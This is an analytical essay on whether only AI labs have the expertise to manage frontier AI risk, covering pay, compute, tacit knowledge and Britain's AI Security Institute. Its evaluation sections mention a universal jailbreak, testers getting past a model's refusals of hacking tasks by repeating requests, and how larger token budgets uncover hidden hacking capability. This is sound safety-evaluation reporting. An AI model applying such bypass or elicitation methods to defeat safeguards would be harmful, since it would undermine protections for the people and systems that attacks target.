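# The argument that only AI labs have the expertise to manage frontier AI risk

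## What the argument claims

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, known in the field as labs, develop them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Frontier models write software, help with research and carry out long tasks on their own, and the same abilities could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Somebody has to judge how serious such dangers are, find ways to reduce them, and decide when a model is safe enough to use. The expertise argument is that the labs should stay in charge of these tasks because only they have the expertise to do them.

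Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the claim bluntly on NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023. Al-Sibai, in *Ex-Google CEO Says We Should Trust AI Industry to Self-Regulate*, quotes him as saying that "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible" and that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Schmidt wanted the existing companies to set the boundaries instead. Fortune (2023) reported that, in the same broadcast, he worried that early government rules would be too restrictive and asked for an agreement among the main companies to avoid "a race to the bottom". By asking for one, he implicitly conceded that companies left to compete might end up in such a race.

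### Who holds it now, and in what form

The writers who took up the theme in 2025 and 2026 mostly ask for less than Schmidt did. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities comes closest to leaving the labs alone, but even that has government backing. It is a voluntary document that the White House and some of the leading companies released in October 2026. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, mostly welcomed it as a path toward self-regulation.

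In *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, makes a much more detailed case for keeping the labs in the lead under light supervision. The essay appeared in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, and the Foundation for American Innovation (2026), a think tank, also carried it in June. Ball reports knowing nobody in the administration with frontier AI experience, and argues that the leading labs are best placed to write good safety standards because no one yet quite knows what a good standard looks like. Private auditors licensed by the government, not the labs themselves, would check each lab against its own safety plan. Security agencies would also have a role where the government holds most of the relevant knowledge, as with foreign hackers who target the labs. Ball was about to join OpenAI at the time and presents the proposal as a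 personal one.

In addition to the point about expertise, Ball argues that a private auditor could win acceptance abroad more easily than an American agency could. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, Ball also worried that attempts to control the technology could lock society into a bad arrangement. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, also supports independent standards and auditors, but because a federal regulator would answer to the president. Someone could accept either of these last two points and still think that governments are able to understand frontier AI.

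In another version of the argument, the government would borrow staff from the labs. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* reports that Paul Roetzer, the company's founder, guessed on a podcast that the United States has at most about 500 top-tier AI researchers and that none of them would leave a lab for a government job. "The government has to borrow the talent," he concluded. This arrangement has an obvious difficulty, because staff on loan would later return to an employer whose models they had judged.

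In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a former US under secretary for science, doubts that governments can restrain frontier development. He argues that AI development leaves inspectors no physical traces to look for, that countries abandon agreements that become too burdensome, and that the benefits of AI make restraint unpopular. These reasons have little to do with who has the most expertise, so he should not be counted among the argument's supporters. He wants labs to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to open them to a designated government body. The same paper mentions a newer proposal by Schmidt, Philip Zelikow and colleagues for a very large public-private partnership to defend against AI threats, so Schmidt too seems to see a larger role for governments than he did in 2023.

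Not all heads of the labs want to be free of government intervention, either. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that the government should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

### The four premises

None of these people sets the reasoning out in steps. To reach Schmidt's conclusion, though, it needs four premises:

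1. The talent, computing power and know-how needed to handle frontier AI risk sit in the labs.
2. Judging a risk takes the same expertise as building the system.
3. Governments cannot close the gap in time.
4. The labs' advantage in knowledge outweighs their commercial interest.

If all four claims are true, there is a good case for leaving the labs in charge. If any of them is false, the conclusion either no longer follows or has to be weakened to something like Ball's version.

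Few people dispute that the labs have more money, computers and specialists than any public body. But the argument depends on a stronger claim, that the labs have things essential for managing risk which nobody else has or can get. Koonin offers evidence against this claim, noting that the basic design of today's models, a main method of training them and the laws that predict their performance are all in the open literature. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that companies published most of their research until perhaps five years earlier, which also helped outsiders check the systems for safety. He said they now release very little. The two accounts are probably compatible, since the general methods can be public while the details of the newest models stay secret.

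Krueger is describing an information asymmetry, in which the regulated firm knows much more than the regulator. A law can shrink this gap by making the firm hand over documents, but documents can hardly convey tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice. The term comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that we know more than we can tell. A cyclist, for example, usually cannot state the rule she follows to keep her balance. In a lab, tacit knowledge might include a feel for when a training run is going wrong. Ball never uses the term, but *What Should Be Done* makes an argument from tacit knowledge when it claims that safety comes from real-world experience and that nobody can simply think their way to it.

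The argument depends on the premise that judging a frontier model's risks takes nearly the same skills as building the model. If the skills merely overlapped, people outside the labs could still be qualified to judge. Some overlap certainly exists, because testers need skill at elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. An unskilled tester will underrate the danger.

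The obvious outside judges are government AI institutes, public bodies whose technical staff test frontier models and study their risks. They can advise and publish, but the power to stop a release normally lies elsewhere in government. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. Kornbluh (2026) notes in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the department now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Gadinis mentions that AISI received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch and found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. AISI's staff had not built the model, though they did need OpenAI to give them access to it.

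The premise is also doubtful because building a model does not guarantee the ability to judge it. Koonin writes that frontier systems do things their builders do not fully understand. Anthropic, in the filing for its stock market listing, warned that it may deploy models whose behaviour it "cannot adequately verify", a line that Kornbluh quotes. This does not mean that governments can judge the models better, since outside testers may well not understand them either.

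**Whether governments have time.** State capacity is a government's practical ability to do a task, which depends on the people, money, equipment, information and authority it can use. The premise holds only if serious dangers will arrive before governments can build enough capacity, and if shortcuts such as borrowing staff or licensing private auditors won't be enough. The first part has real support. Krueger told the Canadian committee that the imbalance in talent was huge and would take a long time to correct. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that early policy steps were at least a year behind AI's progress, and Ball thought that a safety standard written that month might be irrelevant by September.

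In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) attribute the American shortfall to choices. They argue that for decades the government has stretched laws written for other purposes and industries to cover new technology, and they want Congress to create a new expert agency. If they are right, a legislature can reverse those choices, though a new agency would need time to hire and learn. Belief in the premise can also make it come true, because a government convinced that it can never catch up has no reason to try.

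If nobody outside the labs can judge the danger in time, one response is to trust the labs, but another is to slow AI development. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to back an international slowdown.

**Whether knowledge outweighs interest.** The premise must show that a well-informed judge with money at stake will do better than a less informed judge with none, which takes more than showing that the labs know a great deal. Ball, who favours the labs, points out that a lab recovers much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay costs it money. Ball uses this against slow government approval, but the same pressure applies when a lab's own safety team asks for another month of tests. Karpf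 (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related point about Amodei, who called in September 2026 for a slower pace of development while running the company that was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei has been open about the conflict, in an essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that credited AI companies with "the greatest expertise on how to use those models" and, in the same passage, named them as the next tier of risk.

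The labs sometimes give up revenue for safety. Gadinis recounts that Anthropic judged its most capable model too dangerous for general release in April 2026 and confined it to a small group of cybersecurity partners, and that Microsoft once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. These are real restraints, and a regulator might not have thought of them first. But outsiders cannot easily count the decisions in which the labs put revenue first. The further ahead the labs are in knowledge, the harder it is for anyone else to notice when a commercial motive has distorted a judgement, so evidence that only the labs have the expertise is also evidence that outsiders will struggle to check that they are using it well.

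### Measuring a risk, reducing it and accepting it

The phrase "managing risk" covers measuring how large the danger is, reducing it, and deciding how much of the remaining danger the public should bear. Much of the argument's appeal comes from treating these three tasks as one.

Suppose a model might help an attacker break into hospital computers. Testers ask unskilled volunteers to break into a practice network, and 2 in 100 succeed without the model and 10 in 100 with it. Engineers then add safeguards that refuse suspicious requests, which lowers the second figure to 4 in 100 but also turns away some hospital staff who are looking for security flaws in their own systems. Measuring the risk accurately takes expertise, and so does building the safeguards, which very likely requires the lab's. Whether the lab should then release the model depends on how one weighs a few more break-ins against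 faster repairs and all the model's other uses, and on whether the patients who would suffer from the break-ins have any say. A security engineer can explain to those patients what the choice involves, but her training gives her no special authority to make it for them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have deep expertise, yet they set different limits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the difference by saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes the remark and objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Altman may have the balance right, but if expertise settled the question, the two labs would probably set more similar limits.

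Polls suggest that the public would choose more caution. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. These polls are a rough guide because each worded the question differently, and a lab cannot tell from a wish for a slower pace whether a risk of 4 in 100 is acceptable.

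Outside checks on the labs have the same problem. Landemore and Tang point out that evaluators whom the labs engage judge the models against risk thresholds that the labs set. However well these evaluators measure, the labs still decide how much risk is acceptable. Ball admits that auditing a lab against its own safety plan invites this criticism, but replies that no one else can yet write a better plan. That is a fair answer about how to test a model or build a safeguard, but a much weaker one about how much danger other people should live with.

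### Too much deference already?

Some critics think policy already relies too heavily on technologists. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, the computer scientist Mittelsteadt (2023) complains that officials ask people who understand how AI works about labour markets, copyright and education, subjects on which those people have no special knowledge. Of the 26 members of a White House advisory committee on AI, 22 were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives.

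Mittelsteadt's best example is a task force that studied whether the government should give researchers shared computing power. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page report had detailed plans for running the service but only two paragraphs on the problem it was meant to solve. That problem was largely economic, because it depended on whether the cost of computing really kept newcomers out of AI. Mittelsteadt thought that in most cases it did not. His view looks doubtful now for anyone who hopes to train a frontier model, but an economist on the task force would at least have raised the question. This objection to relying only on technical experts counts against leaving decisions to the labs, and nearly as much against a government agency staffed only by engineers.

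The best reply is that officials without technical staff end up deferring more to the companies. *Position* (2024), a paper subtitled "Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance", lists questions that a regulator has to answer at each stage of its work. It has to work out what AI systems can do and what risks might follow, then which systems should count as high-risk and what developers should disclose, and finally whether developers are obeying the rules. A regulator that cannot answer these questions itself will probably have to ask the companies it regulates. The senators who looked to Altman and two other witnesses for solutions in May 2023 were in roughly that position.

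Mittelsteadt accepts much of this. In the same essay, he cites a survey in which 87% of federal leaders saw significant gaps in their agencies' AI resources, and recalls the disastrous 2013 launch of Healthcare.gov as a warning of what happens when a government lacks technical skill. The dispute is over who should work alongside the engineers and who should make the final decisions. Mittelsteadt wants Congress to stop reserving leadership posts for technical experts. He also wants more officials from other fields trained to work on AI, as the State Department was trying to do by assigning diplomats to study a single technology for several years.

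## The gap in pay, computing power and know-how

Public bodies cannot match the labs' pay, and they own far less computing power. How much these gaps matter for the expertise argument depends on how far judging risk requires highly paid staff and large amounts of computing power, and on whether know-how stays inside the companies that first acquire it.

### Pay

Anthropic disclosed a pay bill of $1.7 billion for a single quarter when it updated the prospectus for its stock market listing in November 2026. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the average at $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year. That average includes lawyers and sales staff as well as researchers, and a few very large packages probably raise it. Stock made up $1.1 billion of the total, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news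 site DoNews. Without the stock, Anthropic's 5,300 employees cost the company an average of roughly $450,000 each a year in salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll tax.

OpenAI gives its employees even more stock, an average of $1.5 million each. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, calls this the highest figure for any tech startup in history. According to TechSpot, OpenAI had about 4,000 staff at the time, and the average was 34 times what 18 other large technology companies typically gave before they went public.

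Among the outsiders, METR comes closest to matching the labs' pay. It is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what frontier models can do on their own. On its *Careers* page, METR promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", and it gives figures in its job advertisements. *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, a March 2026 listing, offered between $285,548 and $503,116. In another version, METR gave a range of $250,000 to $450,000 and said it might pay exceptional researchers much more. Anthropic's $450,000 falls inside both ranges, so METR's promise looks fair for cash pay. But a nonprofit has no stock to give, so a researcher who moves there from Anthropic might keep her salary and still lose most of her income.

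Governments pay well below that. Most offers at Britain's AISI fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its September 2026 job advertisement *Misuse Red Team*. The top level has a base salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395, so Britain already pays its best AI specialists nearly double the normal rate for their grade. The top package was also £145,000 in a 2025 AISI advertisement, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, with a £68,770 base and a £76,230 allowance. Totals at the other levels were also the same in both years. AISI had raised base pay and cut the allowance by the same amount, which gave staff slightly better pensions but no increase in total pay.

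The American ceiling is almost identical. The highest grade (GS-15) on the ordinary federal pay scale topped out at $195,200 in 2025, and £145,000 was about $195,000 at the mid-2026 exchange rate. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants the government to expand CAISI, bases its estimates on that federal salary. It thinks senior researchers and team leaders would need more, and notes that special hiring rules allow it.

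Suppose AISI, which spends roughly £66 million a year, employed 100 specialists on £145,000 each. Their pay would come to £14.5 million a year, about 22% of that spending, and pension contributions would add a little over £2 million. If AISI tried to match the labs by paying each specialist £1 million, which is close to Anthropic's average cost per employee, their pay would come to £100 million, about one and a half times its entire annual spending.

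AISI would not have to match the labs' pay for everyone, though. If it paid £1 million each to ten leading people and £145,000 each to the other 90, the total would be about £23 million, or 35% of the budget. A rich country could easily afford this. The difficulty is political, because a minister would have to defend paying some civil servants about seven times as much as their colleagues.

### Where the specialists go, and why some take less

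Most new AI PhDs go into industry, where pay is higher. In the United States and Canada, about 71% did so in 2022, while 20% went to universities, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2024. In 2011 the shares were almost equal, at about 41% each. Only 0.7% went into government in 2021, according to the previous year's edition of the index. These figures cover all of industry, not just the AI labs, and are several years old.

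Companies also recruit heavily from universities later on, aiming for the most promising people. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, cite a model built on data from nearly seven million papers. In that model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with an average number of citations.

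In his Canadian testimony, published on openparliament.ca, Krueger attributed the imbalance in talent to investors, who are betting that the labs will build AI able to do everybody's job and earn trillions of dollars from it. The labs spend part of that investment on salaries nobody else can offer. He expected the gap to close only slowly, but thought a government should start by regulating the companies more seriously and holding them to account, without waiting to catch up. The expertise argument assumes the opposite order, that a government must become competent before it may make rules. Krueger's explanation also implies that the gap could shrink without any public effort, because the labs' salaries would fall if investors became less optimistic.

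The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes AISI staff who gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies for what some of them called a government "tour of duty". Xander Davies, who leads a team that attacks models' safeguards, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Ian Hogarth, a co-founder of the institute and an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest, a choice he called "expensive" but right. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and were discussing a valuation of $900 billion by the time of the interview.

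Besides duty, the work itself probably draws some people to AISI, and it may matter more than the chance to publish. The institute gives staff access to several companies' models before release, whereas an Anthropic employee would not normally get to attack an unreleased OpenAI model. AISI staff are also free from product deadlines and have a direct line to the prime minister's office. The chance to publish cannot explain much of the institute's appeal. Sanders and Schneier mention studies which found that researchers accept salaries about 20% lower for industry jobs in which they can publish their work, but AISI's top package is some 85% below Anthropic's average and the institute keeps a good deal of its research private.

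Recruiting through appeals to duty has weaknesses. Tours of duty end, and many who leave AISI will find that the labs are the employers most eager to hire them. Staff who expect to apply to a lab in two years may be gentler with it now. Staff on loan from the labs pose much the same problem. Appeals to duty also work best on people who already worry about AI, so the institute's staff may not represent the range of expert opinion.

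The resignations of autumn 2026 show that expertise can also leave a lab. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* on October 8, urging others to leave too.

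Two departures are few for companies with thousands of employees, and leaving a lab doesn't mean joining a government. People who leave also lose access to the lab's unreleased models, internal data and staff, and the field moves so fast that their knowledge will start to go out of date within months. Still, the person who wrote a lab's safety reports is about as expert on that lab's safety as anyone could be, so it is hard to argue that the labs must be in charge because the experts work there while dismissing those experts' reasons for leaving.

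If the most cautious employees follow Bengio's advice and leave, the labs will have fewer people willing to argue for another month of tests. Anyone who expects the labs to press ahead regardless therefore has a reason to want those people to stay. The case for leaving is stronger if they have somewhere useful to go. A government with suitable posts open in September 2026, at even half of METR's pay, could have tried to hire both Coxon and Robinson.

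### Computing power

No public research body comes close to the labs' spending on computing. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. About $19 billion of that went on research and development, according to the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 (2026), in *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元*. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power stood at $518 billion in September 2026, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. A month later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put them at roughly $800 billion. Commitments like these are spread over years and pay for serving customers as well as training models.

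The New York Times puts AISI's total government backing at £360 million, or about $480 million. At its 2025 rate, OpenAI spends that much in a little over five days, and spends the $10 million that the newspaper reports for CAISI this year in under three hours. Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, cost about £225 million, which OpenAI spends in less than four days.

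Public institutions can train their own models. Sanders and Schneier point to Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities built with the national supercomputing centre and released along with its data and code. But its makers did not try to compete with frontier models. If managing the risk of a frontier model required the means to train one, the labs would be right on this point.

Testing a model costs far less than training one. A model's work is usually measured in tokens, short pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a simulated cyberattack in which the model uses 100 million tokens at roughly $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

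**Tests with low token limits can mislead.** A tester normally gives the model a fixed number of tokens and records a failure when they run out. AISI suspected that many of these failures came from the limit rather than the model. It tested this in *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, by giving frontier models token limits from small to very large and tracking how the results changed. The tasks covered hacking, software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. The experiment varied test-time compute, which is the computing power a model uses while it works on a task, as opposed to the power used to train it.

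The method was deliberately simple. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper on the study, each attempt was allowed 5 to 30 million tokens, between ten and a thousand times the usual limit. When the record of a model's work grew too long for it to handle, the software replaced the earlier steps with the model's own summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and a second model ended the attempt if the answers became repetitive. Allowing so many answers seems realistic for hacking, where an attacker soon finds out whether a method works and can try another, but less so for an exam question.

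Models performed much better with larger token budgets. They solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only when given at least 10 million tokens, and a few of these tasks required as many as 50 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Performance on mathematics and academic questions improved by about 22% with budgets of up to 5 million. A full attack on The Last Ones, the institute's simulated company network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

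The effect is clearest in the "time horizon", which AISI defines as the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The best models had an estimated time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per hacking task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. A regulator who saw only the results from the smaller budget would underestimate what the models could do. She would also underestimate how fast the danger was growing, because the upward trend over the past year is about 60% steeper when AISI measures it with the larger budget.

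A small budget hides the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs, *T*, grows with the time it would take a skilled person, *h*, roughly as

*T* ∝ *h*^*k*, with *k* between about 0.7 and 1.0.

If *k* is 1, a task twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If *k* is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many. In either case, a fixed token limit that is enough for short tasks cuts off long ones, such as a serious attack on a company or a hospital. AISI has checked this relationship only for hacking and software engineering, and individual tasks vary a great deal around it. Extra tokens also don't help with every kind of task. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit, probably because a model can test code by running it but can't test medical advice that way.

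The finding cuts both ways for the expertise argument. It supports the claim that testing takes skill and money, since a naive tester would have missed most of what these models could do. But the amount of money is modest. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a related paper, describes a full hacking evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. If every run used its full allowance, the total would be

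5 × 107 × 50 million = 26.75 billion tokens.

At $85 per 100 million tokens, that costs about $23,000. The newest models may cost more, and a thorough assessment would also cover biology, chemistry and the model's safeguards, and would be repeated whenever the lab changed something. Even if all this cost a hundred times as much, the total would be $2.3 million, which AISI could pay from its current budget. IFP's plan for a larger CAISI budgets only 8% as much for computing as for staff and overheads. AISI's results suggest that this share may be too low, but staff would remain the main expense even if the share doubled.

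Testers can also use less computing power. The same related paper found that 20 short runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, were enough to tell one generation of models from the next. But the short runs could not reliably predict which new tasks a better model would manage, which a government worried about a particular kind of attack needs to know.

A lack of computing power is a poor reason for leaving tests to the labs. Lack of access is a more serious obstacle to outside testing. A closed model runs only on computers that the lab controls, and outsiders can test it before release only if the lab agrees or a law compels the lab to allow it. The labs' computing power matters a great deal for reducing risk, as opposed to measuring it. Finding out whether a different training method makes a model safer requires training models, and results from small ones may not hold for the largest.

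### Know-how

Nuclear weapons are an older test case for the idea that a dangerous technology depends on know-how nobody can write down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew on interviews with American bomb designers. The basic physics had been public for decades, and the weapons laboratories had plenty of documents and computer programs. But the designers explained that the programs never captured the physics completely, so someone had to judge when to trust them. New designers developed that judgement over years of working with experienced colleagues, partly by seeing how real explosions compared with predictions.

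Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and British scientists had worked on the wartime project at Los Alamos, yet both countries took longer than the United States to build a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi took this as further evidence that written designs were not enough. They concluded that if all design work stopped for long enough, the skill could die out with the people who had it, and nuclear weapons would in a sense be uninvented. A later generation could invent them again but would have to relearn much of what had been lost.

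MacKenzie and Spinardi's study of nuclear weapons is probably the best historical support for the claim that the labs know things a regulator cannot learn from documents. It has limits even for nuclear weapons, since some of the Soviet and British delay came from the slow production of plutonium rather than a lack of tacit knowledge, and both countries eventually succeeded. The comparison with AI is looser still, because a bomb designer saw only a small number of full tests in a career, all of them secret, whereas an AI researcher can run experiments every day and take her habits to a new employer. The study's evidence also shows that the skill comes from practice, and the people who had it worked in government-funded laboratories, so a government can pay people to develop it.

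**How quickly others catch up.** If only the leading labs had the know-how, rivals who could not see their methods would fall steadily further behind. In a comparison published in July 2026, AISI measured the gap in hacking ability between "closed" models, which only the developer can run, and "open-weight" models, whose parameters anyone can download. The open-weight models were GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, both Chinese companies.

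The first part of the comparison used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones for experts with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's model matched one from five months earlier. The second part used simulated attacks on whole networks, with ten runs per model and up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older, while DeepSeek's model fell short of a weaker closed model of about the same age. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

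AISI had limited the short tasks to 2.5 million tokens, which it had just shown was too few to measure the best models' full ability. When it repeated the exercise with 50 million tokens and a larger set of tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before. AISI warned that the result cannot be used to predict how soon open-weight models will reproduce the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. A joint assessment with CAISI later in July, listed on AISI's *Blog*, found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American models.

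CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2's abilities overall, not just in hacking. It judged the model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. It also noted that Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, less than a hundredth of OpenAI's. Revenue is not the same as spending, and Z.ai has also raised money from investors. Still, a far smaller company without access to the leaders' secrets matched the level they had reached half a year earlier.

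Copying explains some of this. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported that month. In a Reuters report of November 2026, an unnamed American official said that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side estimated how much it contributed, and each has an interest in its own version. AISI measured the lag but did not investigate its causes.

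Distillation is probably not the full explanation. A lab can't learn from a stronger model's answers how to run thousands of chips for months, or how to make a model cheap to use. At advertised prices, the 100-million-token attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and $1.19 with DeepSeek's. Thinner profit margins may account for part of that difference, but much of it probably comes from good engineering. However, both Chinese models were further behind in the long network attacks than in the short tasks, as one would expect if distillation passes on single skills more easily than the ability to carry out a plan with many steps. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, so this pattern is only a hint.

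If copying explains most of the catching up, the followers can't overtake the leading labs, and only a few companies will know how to build the next frontier model. Even then, those companies reveal part of what they know whenever they sell access to a model. The developers that caught up, such as Z.ai, employ engineers who build models for a living, so their success doesn't make a government office expert. But the lag does show that people outside the leading labs can acquire the relevant skills fairly quickly when they have money and practise constantly.

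Outside experts lack some of the know-how only because companies keep it secret. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers are not told how the top models are trained. Krueger told the Canadian committee that independent experts need to know what data went into a model, which training methods the company used, and what safeguards and monitoring it has in place. A company could write most of this down in a week, but even the most experienced tester could not reliably guess it.

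The lag also weakens the claim that the labs can manage the risk alone. A lab can monitor its own model, ban users who misuse it, and withdraw it. Nobody can do any of that once someone has published an open-weight model of similar ability, and users can remove whatever safeguards it came with. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that open-weight models remain far behind on safety in general. This is evidence of the leading labs' skill at building safeguards, which their rivals have either not learned or not tried to copy. But on AISI's estimate, those safeguards hold off the risk for only 4 to 7 months. Hospitals, banks and power companies have to repair their own systems in that time, and the labs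 cannot do it for them.

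## Britain's AI Security Institute and its test of Claude Mythos Preview

When Eric Schmidt said in May 2023 that nobody in government could get AI right, he was close to the truth about Britain. The department in charge of technology policy had roughly 1,500 civil servants, and only one, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had done research on frontier AI. He had paused his PhD to join the month before. By the spring of 2026 the same department had a team of about 100 people testing frontier models, and Anthropic gave them one that it would not release to the public. Britain offers the clearest evidence so far on whether a government can build this expertise in time, and also some evidence on how much the expertise is worth when the labs decide what the government may test.

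### Building the team

The government announced a taskforce on AI models in April 2023 and gave it £100 million, Computer Weekly reported. Ian Hogarth became its chair in June. In its first progress report that September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) quoted Schmidt's remark and answered that it "cannot be true if society is to successfully navigate" AI's rate of progress. This reply is weak, since something can be necessary and still be impossible, but the taskforce's hiring was a better argument against the remark.

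The taskforce measured its expertise by adding up its members' years of frontier AI experience. Rajkumar had three years, and eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived, the team had more than 50. By the second progress report that autumn, the total had reached 150, according to Hogarth in *Frontier AI Taskforce*. This is a generous way to count, because hiring one senior professor can add ten years.

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced it at a summit at Bletchley Park. It hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, according to updates on AISI's blog. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the technical team at more than 30 that May. By mid-2026 the institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

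Published figures for AISI's staff in 2026 differ slightly. In May, the New York Times reported "roughly 100 employees", while AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus separate policy, operations and strategy teams. The newspaper probably counted only the technical staff, in which case the whole organisation is noticeably larger than 100. The £360 million the newspaper mentions is the government's total backing, enough for about five and a half years at the current rate of spending. AISI also advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing equipment, but that equipment belongs to national programmes shared with other researchers.

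Pay partly explains this growth, since AISI's technical allowance nearly doubles what a specialist earns. But the Frontier AI Taskforce said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join, and it blamed the labs' prestige and the chance to learn there as well as their salaries. It therefore tried to make the government job as much like a lab job as possible, with the same resources that researchers would find at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, including access to the models. Those three companies helped with recruitment by promising British researchers early access to their new models, a promise that Sunak announced in June 2023, according to Morrison in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*.

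Well-known recruits probably attracted others. Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, arrived in October 2023 and became chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving, now the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, a research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Supporters of the expertise argument can fairly point out that much of AISI's know-how came from the labs. But people who left the labs brought it with them, which weakens the claim that only the labs can have it.

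The prime minister's interest also saved time. Hogarth reported jointly to Sunak and the technology secretary, and the taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came straight from running Sunak's domestic private office. The taskforce called itself a start-up inside government, but the Treasury still controlled its spending in the usual way, and its staff followed the ordinary rules on conflicts of interest and on jobs after leaving. Presumably its advantage was that it could call somebody senior when an approval got stuck. Hogarth wrote in the 2024 report that he would leave readers "to speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome".

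This backing has continued under Sunak's successors. Leung went on to advise Keir Starmer on AI, and Andy Burnham's government made her the institute's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

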